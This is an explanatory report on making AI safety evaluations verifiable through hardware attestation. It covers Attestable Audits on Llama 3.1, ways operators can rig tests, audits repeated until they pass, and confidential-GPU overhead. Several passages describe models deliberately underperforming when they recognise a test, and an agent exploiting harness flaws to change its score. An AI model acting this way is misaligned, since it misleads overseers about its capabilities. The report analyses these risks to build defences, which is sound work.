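Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests that a phone or laptop can't handle, is the best-known attempt to let outsiders inspect attested AI software. When Apple announced it in June 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production build and to enter each build's measurements in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. A user's device sends data only to a server whose measurements appear in the log. Apple later let researchers run the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac and released source code for some components.

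Researchers can therefore examine what Apple runs, though much of it is available only in compiled form, which takes longer to understand than source code. An evaluator could adopt the log rule directly, so that the developer's key service would release the weights only to harnesses whose measurements appear in the log.

In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for keeping a model's weights encrypted until attestation shows that a machine meets the developer's conditions. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a key broker checks the attestation before it releases the decryption key, much like the cloud key services mentioned earlier. OPAQUE says it ran this process on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds.

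OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software development kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. If so, a Python toolkit of realistic size can be reproducible. But the figure is OPAQUE's own, and it doesn't cover a harness or a set of weights. The public demonstration shows less than the company's own run because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program with made-up evidence, and the 91 checks in the test suite leave out the cryptographic verification of the GPU.

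The standard protects the developer, who can refuse to release weights to a harness they have not approved. The public benefits from it only if the parties also publish the approved measurement and the test result.

### Parts of a test that escape measurement

So far "the harness" has meant a program and a file of questions. But many current safety tests are agentic, meaning the model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. In these tests, many other things also affect the score.

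The settings are the simplest example. Inspect accepts options when it starts, including one that limits the run to chosen items. If the operator ran only the 50 questions out of 400 that the model handles best, the weights, harness and dataset would all still have the right hashes. To prevent this, the evaluator can put the settings in the measured image or add them to the file that is hashed to produce h_E, the published hash of the harness and questions. Confidential AI's broker similarly withholds the key from a workload that runs the approved image with different arguments.

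The system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before the user's text, needs the same treatment. A line such as "decline anything that might be dangerous" could raise a refusal rate considerably. If the prompt is in the reviewed test file, the file's hash covers it. The chat template, a short piece of code that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads, is easier to overlook. It is often distributed with the weights and can insert a default system prompt. In the previous section's example, h_W covered only the four weight files, so a developer could have changed the template and still matched h_W.

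Sampling settings, such as the temperature that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can be trusted if the measured serving software applies them. When the model runs behind an outside service, the harness can only request them. Some recent OpenAI models reject a temperature setting under certain conditions, and since September Inspect has dropped the setting in those cases and logged a warning, so the code would specify one temperature while the model ran with another.

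An operator may also be able to intervene during the run. Since August, Inspect has let operators change a running test's limits on time, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and messages. In a test of dangerous capabilities, halving the token limit could make a capable model fail a hacking task and so appear safe. Inspect began to record such changes in its logs on 30 August, so the signed result should include the hash of the full log along with the score. A stricter harness would refuse commands after launch. It should also switch off Inspect's store of earlier model answers, because a host that could write to that store might supply answers from another model.

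UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect handles the model's tool calls in its main process, but that the work itself, such as running a shell command, often happens in an isolated environment called a sandbox. The sandbox may be on a different machine, since UK AISI's list of extensions includes Kubernetes clusters, Amazon virtual machines and the cloud service Modal. In that case, the quote would cover the model and the harness but not the computer the model was trying to break into. If the host secretly fixed the weakness in that computer, a model that could have exploited it would fail.

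The sandbox can vary even on a measured machine. Inspect's users typically define it in a Dockerfile, which may install whatever package versions are current, so the same Dockerfile can produce different sandboxes in March and May. Inspect also downloads compiled helper programs for its sandboxes. It did not check their hashes before 30 August 2026, then only warned about mismatches by default until 16 September, when it began rejecting them. An enclave running a version from before 16 September could have had a correct launch measurement and then fetched and run a helper that nobody had reviewed.

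Internet access is harder to control, because websites change and the host controls the network connection. UK AISI built its own sandboxing tools partly because existing ones could block the internet access that some realistic tasks require. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* places network connections outside the protection of its confidential-container design, and notes that an operator can always disrupt a workload by stopping it. A developer that hosts its own test could slow the connection until the agent ran out of time. An evaluator can replace the live internet with a saved copy and publish its hash, though this makes the test less realistic. If the test needs the live internet, she can record the traffic and agree beforehand how many failed connections make a run void.

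The way the harness reports a failure also matters. Before version 0.3.260, Inspect passed some Docker failures to the model as if they were the output of its command, so a reader of the log could easily have blamed the model. Inspect now reports that the sandbox was unavailable.

Many tests have answers too varied for a simple comparison, so a second model grades them, often through another company's service. The enclave can prove that it sent 200 answers to a certain address and received 200 grades, but not which model produced them. If the company updated its grader and 20 borderline answers went from "harmful" to "safe", the reported safety rate would rise by ten percentage points. An outside grader also sees the questions and answers, which the parties may have worked hard to hide. It is better to run an open-weight grader inside the enclave, with its own published hash, though it takes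 up GPU memory and may be a weaker judge. Inspect had a less visible problem, in which a test with no named grader could fall back on the model under evaluation to grade its own answers. In August, UK AISI added an option that requires a separate grader.

Even a fully measured harness may change after launch. The model under test can run commands, and several of Inspect's recent fixes concern programs or files that an agent could plant for the harness to run or read. If a model used such a flaw to change its score, the quote would still show the approved harness. NVIDIA similarly says of its own architecture that attestation establishes that the expected software started, but does not remove flaws from it.

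### Secret questions and public review

A public review of everything would expose the questions. One compromise is to publish the harness code and commit to the questions by hash. This works well for a plain list of questions and answers.

In Inspect, though, a dataset item can include files, sandbox configuration and a setup script as well as a question, so the dataset may contain programs that run during the test. A reviewer who read only the public code would miss them. The public harness could refuse items that contain scripts, but that would rule out many agentic tests. If it accepts them, somebody has to read the secret dataset too.

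The developer has a good reason to read the secret part of the evaluation, since hostile code might leak its weights, but it also has a reason to misuse what it learns. The evaluator wrote the secret part, so it can't credibly be the only reviewer. The PySyft software used in the double-blind tests of the Google model requires both sides to approve the code before it runs, which protects both but gives the public no independent opinion. A third party, perhaps a government institute or a second evaluator, could read the material in confidence and sign a statement such as "I have read the file with hash h_E, and it contains 400 questions about laboratory protocols and no code." If the secret part includes programs, the attestable build described earlier can connect the source code the reviewer read to the program that ran, without revealing the source to anyone else.

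Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would know who made the claim and exactly which file it covered. If the evaluator later retires the questions and publishes them with the random number that protected the hash, anyone can check the reviewer's statement.

The evaluator can also allow a partial check much earlier. Before the test, she publishes a separate hash for each question, computed from the question and its own random number. After the run, a public lottery picks some questions for her to reveal. Suppose 40 of the 400 are defective, perhaps because any model would pass them. If she reveals 20 questions, the chance that none of the defective ones appears is about 12%. If she reveals 40, the chance falls to about 1%, but she loses a tenth of her test.

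## Attestable Audits: a complete protocol tried on Llama 3.1

In June 2025 Schnabl and colleagues, four computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, proposed a design that addresses all five links, including the one between the tested model and the model the public uses. They built a prototype and used it to run three benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

In Attestable Audits, an auditor writes the test and shares its code and data only with a regulator, who has to agree to them. Neither the auditor nor the developer trusts the host.

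### Six goals and two adversaries

The paper numbers its security goals G1 to G6:

- G1, model verifiability: the signed report includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- G2, audit verifiability: the result belongs to an approved version of the audit.
- G3, confidentiality: the weights and the audit data stay secret.
- G4, transparency: the public gets the enclave's base image, the steps for building it, and the hashes of the model and the audit.
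- G5, statelessness: no trace of one user's prompts remains for the next user to find.
- G6, output verifiability: a user can check that an answer came from the audited model.

The first adversary, A1, controls the network and can read, change or forge messages. The second, A2, controls the machine and can copy its memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state (a rollback), or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial of service, in which an attacker stops messages from arriving. This exclusion is common because encryption can't guarantee delivery, but it means the protocol doesn't cover a developer who blocks the upload of an embarrassing result.

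Both adversaries work from outside the enclave. A model that behaves differently when someone tests it is on neither list.

### Preparing, auditing and serving

Each of the three protocols begins with the key exchange described in the first section. For this exchange, the enclave publishes an opening report containing its new public key.

The preparation protocol quantizes models that are too large for the enclave, meaning it stores each weight with fewer bits. This saves memory but changes their behaviour somewhat.

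1. The developer sends the full model M, encrypted.
2. The enclave decrypts M and computes the quantized version M_q.
3. It hashes both, and the hardware signs the two hashes together.
4. The enclave returns M_q to the developer in encrypted form, publishes the signed record and shuts down.

Outsiders can then accept a file with the hash H(M_q) as a quantized version of M without seeing either model.

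The audit protocol takes secrets from two parties.

1. The developer sends M_q. The auditor sends the audit code AC and the dataset AD.
2. The enclave puts the model and the audit code in a sandbox, so that neither can interfere with the program that takes the hashes.
3. The audit code runs and produces one aggregated result, R.
4. The enclave hashes the model and the audit, gets the hardware's signature, publishes R and the signed record in the transparency log, and shuts down.

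According to the paper's text, this record binds the result to the model and the audit. In the pseudocode, however, the signing call covers only H(M_q) and H(AC+AD), and the enclave publishes the result, R, separately. This is probably a slip, because the record's name includes R. But an engineer who copied the pseudocode would break link 4, because the signature would not cover the result.

The serving protocol, which the paper calls inference, covers link 5.

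1. The enclave downloads the earlier records from the log and includes them in its opening report, so that a user sees the audit before sending anything.
2. The developer sends the model. The enclave hashes it and stops if the hash doesn't match the records.
3. The user sends an encrypted prompt p, and the model produces an answer x.
4. The hardware signs the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result together. The enclave encrypts the answer and this record for the user, then shuts down.

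| Protocol | What the signed record ties together | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | H(M), H(M_q) | This file is a quantized version of that model |
| Audit | H(M_q), H(AC+AD), R | This model got this result on this audit |
| Serving | H(M), p, x, R | The model with this audit result gave this answer to this prompt |

Schnabl and colleagues also propose using the serving record to prove that an audit missed something. If a model with a clean audit gives a user instructions for making a poison, she can show the record to a regulator, and the developer can't claim that she invented the answer or got it from another model. The researchers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly prove, after an accident, that the model driving it had passed its audit.

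### Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CPU cores, without a GPU, inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. Schnabl and colleagues quantized the model to 4 bits to save memory and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), XSum (summarising documents) and ToxicChat (messages to a chatbot, a few of which try to make it misbehave).

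They then repeated the tests without an enclave in three ways: on a cheaper machine with the same number of cores, on the same machine with all its cores, and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU with the model at 16-bit precision.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
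| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The model ran only about 10% slower in the enclave than on the same number of ordinary cores. It cost 2.2 times as much to run, mainly because an enclave has to share its machine with a host system, so the team had to rent twice as many cores as the enclave used.

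The paper's conclusion gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but in the paper's table that is the ratio for the plain processor ($2.61 to $0.12). The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price. The paper's "100×" slow-down also comes from the plain processor; the enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU. These ratios slightly favour the enclave, because it ran a model with a quarter of the bits.

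Speed matters more than price for many current tests. Five hundred agentic tasks of 10,000 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total, would take the GPU about seven hours. The enclave would take a month, though the run would cost only about $290.

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to a figure "as small as 5×", but they didn't build one. The estimate now looks pessimistic, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that a similar Llama model on an H100 lost between 3% and 15% of its throughput in confidential mode. *Attestable Audits* also says that confidential GPUs have no multi-GPU support, but Intel's combined attestation now covers a confidential VM with up to eight GPUs.

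The first three columns come from the same 4-bit model, yet its MMLU accuracy ranges from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to the random choice of words. They had set a fixed seed, a starting number meant to make those choices repeatable, but it evidently didn't make them the same on all three machines. The scoring program could not read the format of about 50 of the enclave's 500 MMLU answers, so it counted them as wrong. Without them, the enclave's accuracy was 57.4%.

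### Whether a quantized model's score speaks for the full one

According to Schnabl and colleagues, a developer can deploy the full model M and use the preparation record to convince others that the audit of M_q is "a valid approximation". But the record proves only where M_q came from. Testing is needed to find out whether M refuses the same requests as M_q.

"Attestable Audits" offers little evidence on this point. In a separate test outside the enclave, the 2-bit version of Llama gave 10 toxic answers out of 500, the 4-bit version gave 12 and the 8-bit version gave 11. With so few toxic answers, the test could easily miss a 50% increase. The prompts also did little to provoke toxic answers, because only 1.78% of ToxicChat's prompts are jailbreak attempts, or about nine in a sample of 500.

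More recent tests have found larger effects. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at 16 bits and in several compressed forms, using 300 items per benchmark. At 4 bits, its MMLU accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points, while its compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. Its truthfulness score hardly changed. An audit of the 4-bit version would therefore have made the full model look more deceptive than it was. Compliance with plainly harmful requests also rose, from 14.7% to 19%, though that difference could be due to chance.

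The opposite error occurs if a developer audits the full model and then serves a compressed one, because the public gets the version with the weaker safeguards. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found some alarming cases among six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. One 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B scored better than the original on a standard measure of text quality, so a check of quality alone would have missed the 68-point drop in its refusal rate.

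The format matters a great deal, though. That case involved GPTQ, one of two 4-bit methods that did badly throughout the study. The Cambridge prototype used another format, Q4_K_M, for which Kadadekar found no such hidden failures and no change in refusals above 2.73 points, as judged by another language model. He still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M models and doesn't consider the format safe by default. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports mixed findings from earlier research. Some studies suggest that moderate quantization makes a model harder to jailbreak, and that larger models change less than small ones.

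An audit of M_q is therefore evidence about M_q, not necessarily about M. If the developer serves M_q, the audit covers the model in use. If it serves M, it should have M audited, which GPU enclaves now make practical for models far larger than the one in the prototype. Otherwise, the developer can also choose the format of the audited model. It could have picked the 2-bit Llama based on toxicity alone, since that version gave the fewest toxic answers, but it also failed most often to give a readable answer on MMLU.

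### Running the audit until it passes

Suppose a model passes if no more than 7 of its 500 answers are toxic, and that each answer has a 2.4% chance of being toxic, the rate in the enclave test. The model will give 12 toxic answers on average and will pass about 9% of the time. A developer who runs the audit twenty times has a better than 80% chance of at least one pass, with a valid signature on it. (In practice runs would vary less, because some prompts provoke a toxic answer almost every time.)

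Developers have done something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that favoured companies could withhold scores they didn't like. The researchers also entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that affiliation can't explain the gap between the identical copies.

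When the audit is secret, the Cambridge protocol stops the developer from repeating it alone, because the auditor has to encrypt the code and data afresh for each new enclave. The auditor therefore knows how many runs there were, but the public doesn't, and an auditor who depends on the developer for access may not want to disclose the number. With a public benchmark such as ToxicChat, the developer could also act as the auditor and repeat the audit alone.

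The transparency log could close this gap, but not in the form the paper describes. The enclave publishes its opening report before it receives any secrets, so an abandoned run might leave a record of its start but not its finish. However, that report contains only the image's measurements and a new key, so nobody could tell which model or audit it concerned. The enclave also doesn't wait for the log to confirm that the report arrived, so a host that cut the connection would leave no trace. The enclave can't count runs itself, because it starts each time with empty memory.

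To expose selective publication, the design would need something like the following:

1. Before the first question, the enclave logs a run number, the developer's name and the hashes of the model and the audit. It starts only when it has a signed receipt from the log.
2. At the end, the enclave sends the result to the log in encrypted form and reveals it to the developer only after a second receipt. Otherwise, the host could read a bad score and then block the upload.
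3. The first result under a run number is final. A host that rolled the enclave back and tried again would be doing so blind.
4. If a run has no result by a deadline, the log shows it as incomplete, and the parties agree beforehand how many incomplete runs they will tolerate.
5. The final record includes the run number, so readers can look up the developer's other runs.

The log has to include the developer's name because a model's hash is easy to change. If the log counted runs per model, 27 slightly different variants would appear as 27 models with one run each. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit private variants, for example to three per company at a time. An attested audit could adopt both rules.

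Even a complete log misses practice runs on the developer's own machines. If the questions are public, a developer can test 27 variants privately and submit the best one to a single attested audit. Secret questions make this much harder, though the developer can still practise on similar ones.

### A proof with every answer

Without the serving protocol, a user would have to detect a substituted model from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes classifiers trained to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. The later tests in *Double Blind Evals* had no equivalent of the serving protocol, so they don't show which model Google serves to the public.

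The protocol would be impractically slow if followed literally, because the enclave shuts down after each answer and a new enclave has to load the model again for the next one. Copying Llama into the prototype's enclave took up to two minutes. An answer of 38 tokens, the median length for the summaries, took about 20 seconds. At two minutes per load, a service that gave a million answers a day would need almost 1,400 enclaves just for loading.

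The obvious change is to keep the model loaded for a whole conversation, and Schnabl and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper a fresh enclave for each user session. The hardware could then sign one report per session, and the enclave could sign each answer with the key in that report, which adds almost no overhead.

Giving each user a separate enclave would still waste most of a GPU's capacity, because GPUs are more efficient when they serve many people at once. In the H100 test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the enclave produced 99 tokens per second for one request and 943 for 64 simultaneous requests. If users shared an enclave, the service would have to rely on the serving software to keep their prompts apart, and goal G5 would depend on code that somebody has to review.

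*IMMACULATE* proposes checking a random sample of answers, which takes less computation than proving every one. The provider publishes a hash of its model and, with each answer, gives the customer a commitment to the numerical scores from which the model chose its words. An auditor later checks the sampled answers against the model that matches the hash. The provider has to store about 1 KB per token, or 500 KB for a 500-token answer, and can delete it after a deadline if nobody asks for a check. If a provider used another model for 5% of its answers and each check were reliable, 60 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. This would probably be enough to deter a company with a reputation to protect, but a user worried about one particular answer would still want proof about that answer.

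Neither method deals with a changed system prompt. The Cambridge team ran ToxicChat with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant. If a developer served the same weights with a prompt that told the model never to refuse, the good audit result would still appear beside every answer.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes that a service also attest to its sampling settings, its filters, its serving code and any rules that steer the model, and log every change to them. Microsoft's Azure confidential inferencing service does part of this. It publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). If an audit record listed the same items, a user could compare it with the policy line by line.

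### A model that underperforms on purpose

Schnabl and colleagues mention models that intentionally underperform in evaluations among the problems that motivate their work, but their protocol doesn't solve this one. If a model recognises a test and hides what it can do, the weights still match the published hash, the approved audit still runs on them, and the result is still the true output of that run. People who rely on the valid signatures will then draw the wrong conclusion about what the model can do, even if it is exactly the model the public is using.

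The serving protocol does stop a cruder version of the trick, in which a provider's software detects test questions and sends them to a better-behaved model. That software would have to be in the measured image, where a reviewer could find it. But nobody can read the same behaviour in a model's weights, where a developer could train it deliberately or it might arise without anyone intending it.

Some tests are easy for a model to recognise. The prototype's MMLU prompt ended with an instruction in capital letters to answer only with A, B, C or D, which few ordinary users would write. A model can also easily lower its score by ignoring the required format. About 50 unintentionally unreadable answers took six points off the enclave's accuracy. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a model could do this deliberately to get a reassuringly low score.

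An auditor who read the answers might notice this, but in this design she sees only R. To protect the weights, the design withholds the transcript even from an honest auditor. A reasonable compromise would be to release a few more numbers, agreed in advance, such as the count of unreadable answers and separate scores for easy and hard questions. A model that passed the hard questions while failing the easy ones would deserve a closer look.

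If the developer has to publish the model's hash before the auditor settles the wording of the questions, the developer can't tune the weights to that wording. This can help against a developer who trains for the test.

The auditor can also use the serving protocol herself by sending some of her questions to the public service as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers with those from the formal audit. The hash in each record confirms that the same model answered both times. If the system prompt and settings were also the same and the model refused far more often in the audit, it was probably responding to the test conditions. The comparison fails if the model recognises the questions themselves, because it will then refuse equally often in both places.

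## What confidential mode costs on H100 and Blackwell GPUs

In published tests, language models ran about 1% to 40% slower inside a GPU enclave than outside one. Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations, but it does slow the exchange of data and commands between the GPU and the CPU. The overall slowdown depends mostly on how often these exchanges happen and how well the serving software handles the delay.

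### Where the time goes

Once the weights and a prompt are in the GPU's memory, the GPU processes them at almost full speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed a large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, on a B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The B300 performed 1,574 trillion operations per second in normal mode and 1,570 trillion in confidential mode. In one test, memory access was about 9% slower in confidential mode. NVIDIA's engineers explain in ACM Queue that GPUs in the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, protect their memory with firewalls that block outside access and let the GPU process the data at full speed.

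Confidential mode makes copying data into the GPU much slower. The GPU cannot read the confidential VM's protected memory, so the driver encrypts the data into a shared buffer, and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. On the B300, this cut the speed from 55 to 11 GB per second. An H200 gave nearly the same figures, so the newer B300 does not remove this bottleneck.

The processor also has to tell the GPU when to start each calculation. Such a command is a launch, and producing the next token can take more than a hundred of them. Confidential mode encrypts these commands too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 3.5 microseconds per launch on a B200 in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. If a step normally takes S microseconds and needs n launches, then

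share of speed lost = 12n / (S + 12n).

They checked this on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, running in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. With eight requests at once, a step took about 4,500 microseconds and needed about 185 launches. The formula predicts a 33% loss of speed, and the measured speed fell by about a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

The formula shows why relative overhead is smaller for big batches. If more simultaneous requests stretched the step to 20,000 microseconds, the overhead from the same 185 launches would be only 10%. A large model also has longer steps, so its relative overhead is smaller unless it needs many more launches. Each request also has some one-off overhead, such as sending in the prompt, which a long answer spreads over more tokens. A small model that answers one short question at a time has none of these advantages.

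Software can avoid most of confidential mode's launch overhead by recording a sequence of launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU sends to the GPU as one command. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent 181 launches separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them as one graph.

Serving software normally copies the latest tokens back to the CPU while the GPU begins the next step. In confidential mode, the program can't continue until the copy finishes, so the GPU has to wait. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B on a B200 with an unmodified version of the serving program SGLang. With 64 requests at once, confidential mode reduced throughput by 39%, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

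The two Blackwell studies disagree about whether launches cause the slowdown. Yin and Wang also traced a slowdown in vLLM, but they ruled out launches and attributed it to small copies to the GPU, which took 44 times as long in confidential mode. NVIDIA sides with Asad and Grunseid, saying that slower launches are often the larger factor. Both studies found that blocked copies contribute to the slowdown, and both teams recovered much of the lost speed by changing how the software handles them.

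### Tests on the H100 and H200

The first widely used figures come from Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. They ran three models on a single H100 and a single H200, using conversations that people had had with a chatbot. With one request at a time, the losses were:

| Model | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 6.2% |
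| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | none measurable | 2.3% |

The loss shrinks as models get larger, in line with the formula, but the loss in the last row would probably have been greater with a faster version of the same model. The compressed 70B model produced only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, more than fifty times slower than the 8B model, though it has only about nine times as many parameters. Each token took 0.4 seconds, so a delay of a few milliseconds was negligible.

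Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a similar overhead of 4.4% to 7.5% for Llama 2 7B on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The overhead fell as the batches and prompts grew.

Confidential mode seems to slow model loading much more than inference. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) sent one H100 a stream of requests for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The GPU served one model at a time, so the server kept swapping them in and out. Normal mode handled 45% to 70% more requests than confidential mode, which means confidential mode reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. Almost the whole gap came from loading, and once a model was loaded, the GPU processed requests at the same rate in both modes. An evaluator who tests one model for an afternoon loads it once and hardly notices the delay, but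 one who compares twenty checkpoints on a short test might.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured larger losses on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential mode cut total output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for Mistral-7B at ten requests per second, and from 994 to 820 for Qwen3-30B-A3B at five. These are losses of 15.0% and 17.5% as a share of normal speed, the measure used for the other figures here. The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential speed.

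The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive in confidential mode, but this is a poor guide to the delay users of a well-run service would notice, because the server was almost certainly overloaded. It was sent ten requests per second, while in a separate test it completed at most about 1.5 Mistral requests per second. Even in normal mode, the average wait for a first token was 280 seconds. Evaluators usually submit all their questions at once and don't mind the queue, so total output matters more to them.

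The larger model lost more here, contrary to the 2024 pattern. One likely reason is that Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so its steps are short for its size. Yin and Wang also saw mixture-of-experts models lose more on a B300, where two lost 25% and 28% and two ordinary models of similar size lost 13% and 14%. Wang and colleagues did not trace where the time went, so they could not confirm the cause.

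The test ran without Secure Boot, which stops a machine from starting software that lacks an approved signature. A careful verifier might reject a VM without this protection, so the test measures speed but does not show that anyone could trust this configuration. Secure Boot acts at start-up, so switching it on should hardly affect the speed of a running model.

*EnclaveX* (2026) reports the largest slowdowns on Hopper GPUs. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with 128-token prompts and answers. The time between tokens rose by 35% to 74%, generally less at larger batch sizes. This means speed fell by roughly 26% to 43%, compared with 8.8% in a 2024 test of the same model and GPU type. The newer test stored the weights in 8 bits and used NVIDIA's optimised software, both of which shorten each step. Improvements that speed up a model in normal mode can therefore increase the percentage of speed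 lost in confidential mode.

### Blackwell and NVIDIA's 98%

NVIDIA advertises inference at "up to 98%" of normal performance on Blackwell. Its own results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a very large mixture-of-experts model, on a B300 server range from 92.5% to 99%. Across its 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests, the average is about 96%. Other Blackwell tests include both better and much worse results:

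| Test | Model and GPUs | Conditions | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, B300 server | Patched SGLang, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | The same, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200 | Unpatched SGLang | 34% to 39% |
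| Yin and Wang | Gemma-4-31B, one B300 | vLLM, 128 requests at once | 14.2% |
| Yin and Wang | GPT-OSS-120B, one B300 | 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |

The results differ partly because NVIDIA tested under conditions that favour confidential mode. It used a large model, patched software and answers of 1,024 tokens, and it measured steady operation after loading. The 1.1% in the last row is easy to misread because the server received so few requests that it could keep up in either mode.

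All three teams have a stake in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang work for Phala, both confidential-computing companies. Still, both pairs published large losses as well as small ones. Asad and Grunseid ran each comparison on the same machine with the same disks, and repeated their main MiniMax test five times in each mode. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and ran most tests only once, so their smaller differences deserve less weight.

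The patches explain a lot of the spread. NVIDIA lists three changes to the serving software:

- A separate worker copies new tokens back, so the main program does not have to wait.
- CUDA graphs cover the reading of prompts as well as the writing of answers.
- The software that picks the fastest version of each calculation uses a different timer, because the usual one is unreliable in confidential mode.

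Asad and Grunseid say that such patches reduce the single-GPU loss from 35–39% to under 1%. The higher loss comes from an 8B model and the lower one from a 72B model, which would have lost less anyway. But they report that the copying worker cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode, so the improvement seems real.

Yin and Wang raised a 27B model's throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second by setting vLLM not to overlap its steps. The model reached 4,522 in normal mode. They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines. They report that it closes up to 92% of the gap between the two modes, but their figures show that the patched server reached 92% of normal speed, which closed about half the gap.

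The parties to an attested evaluation should choose any such patches before they agree on reference values.

### Several GPUs in one server

For models too large for one Hopper GPU, NVIDIA offers a setting called Protected PCIe, which gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them. According to NVIDIA, attestation then covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The links between the GPUs are unencrypted, so the design relies on other customers having no access to them. That gives little assurance if the host itself is suspect.

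Blackwell servers encrypt the NVLink links between GPUs in hardware. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, this works at close to full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured 11% to 18% less bandwidth between B200s, and short messages took about four times as long. The effect on a whole model depends on how much data its GPUs exchange. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 3% when they split it across eight GPUs and 1.5% across four, and the four-GPU version still produced 94% as many tokens as the eight-GPU version. An evaluator can limit the overhead by using no more GPUs than the model needs.

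For long prompts, such as the transcript of an agent's earlier steps, the loss also depends on how the GPUs share the work. If each layer of the model is spread over several GPUs, they must exchange results for every layer. In one series of tests of this arrangement, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With another model, whose attention layers did not need such exchanges, the loss shrank from 11% to 2%.

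A Blackwell server can also give a VM one, two, four or eight GPUs instead of all of them. Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs side by side, each with two B300s, and each VM saw only its own GPUs. They found a gap in the evidence, though. A program on the host, called Fabric Manager, decides how traffic travels between the GPUs, and the VM receives no attestation of that program or of the routes it sets. Link 1 is therefore slightly weaker for several B300s than for one. (NVIDIA also promises "near-unencrypted performance" for Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs across a whole rack.)

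### A test with 10,000 questions

Suppose an evaluator puts 10,000 questions to a model with 140 GB of weights, and each answer is 1,024 tokens long. None of the studies ran exactly this test, but MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s is a reasonable stand-in for an estimate. With answers of that length and 32 requests at once, it produced 2,551 tokens per second in normal mode and 2,372 in confidential mode.

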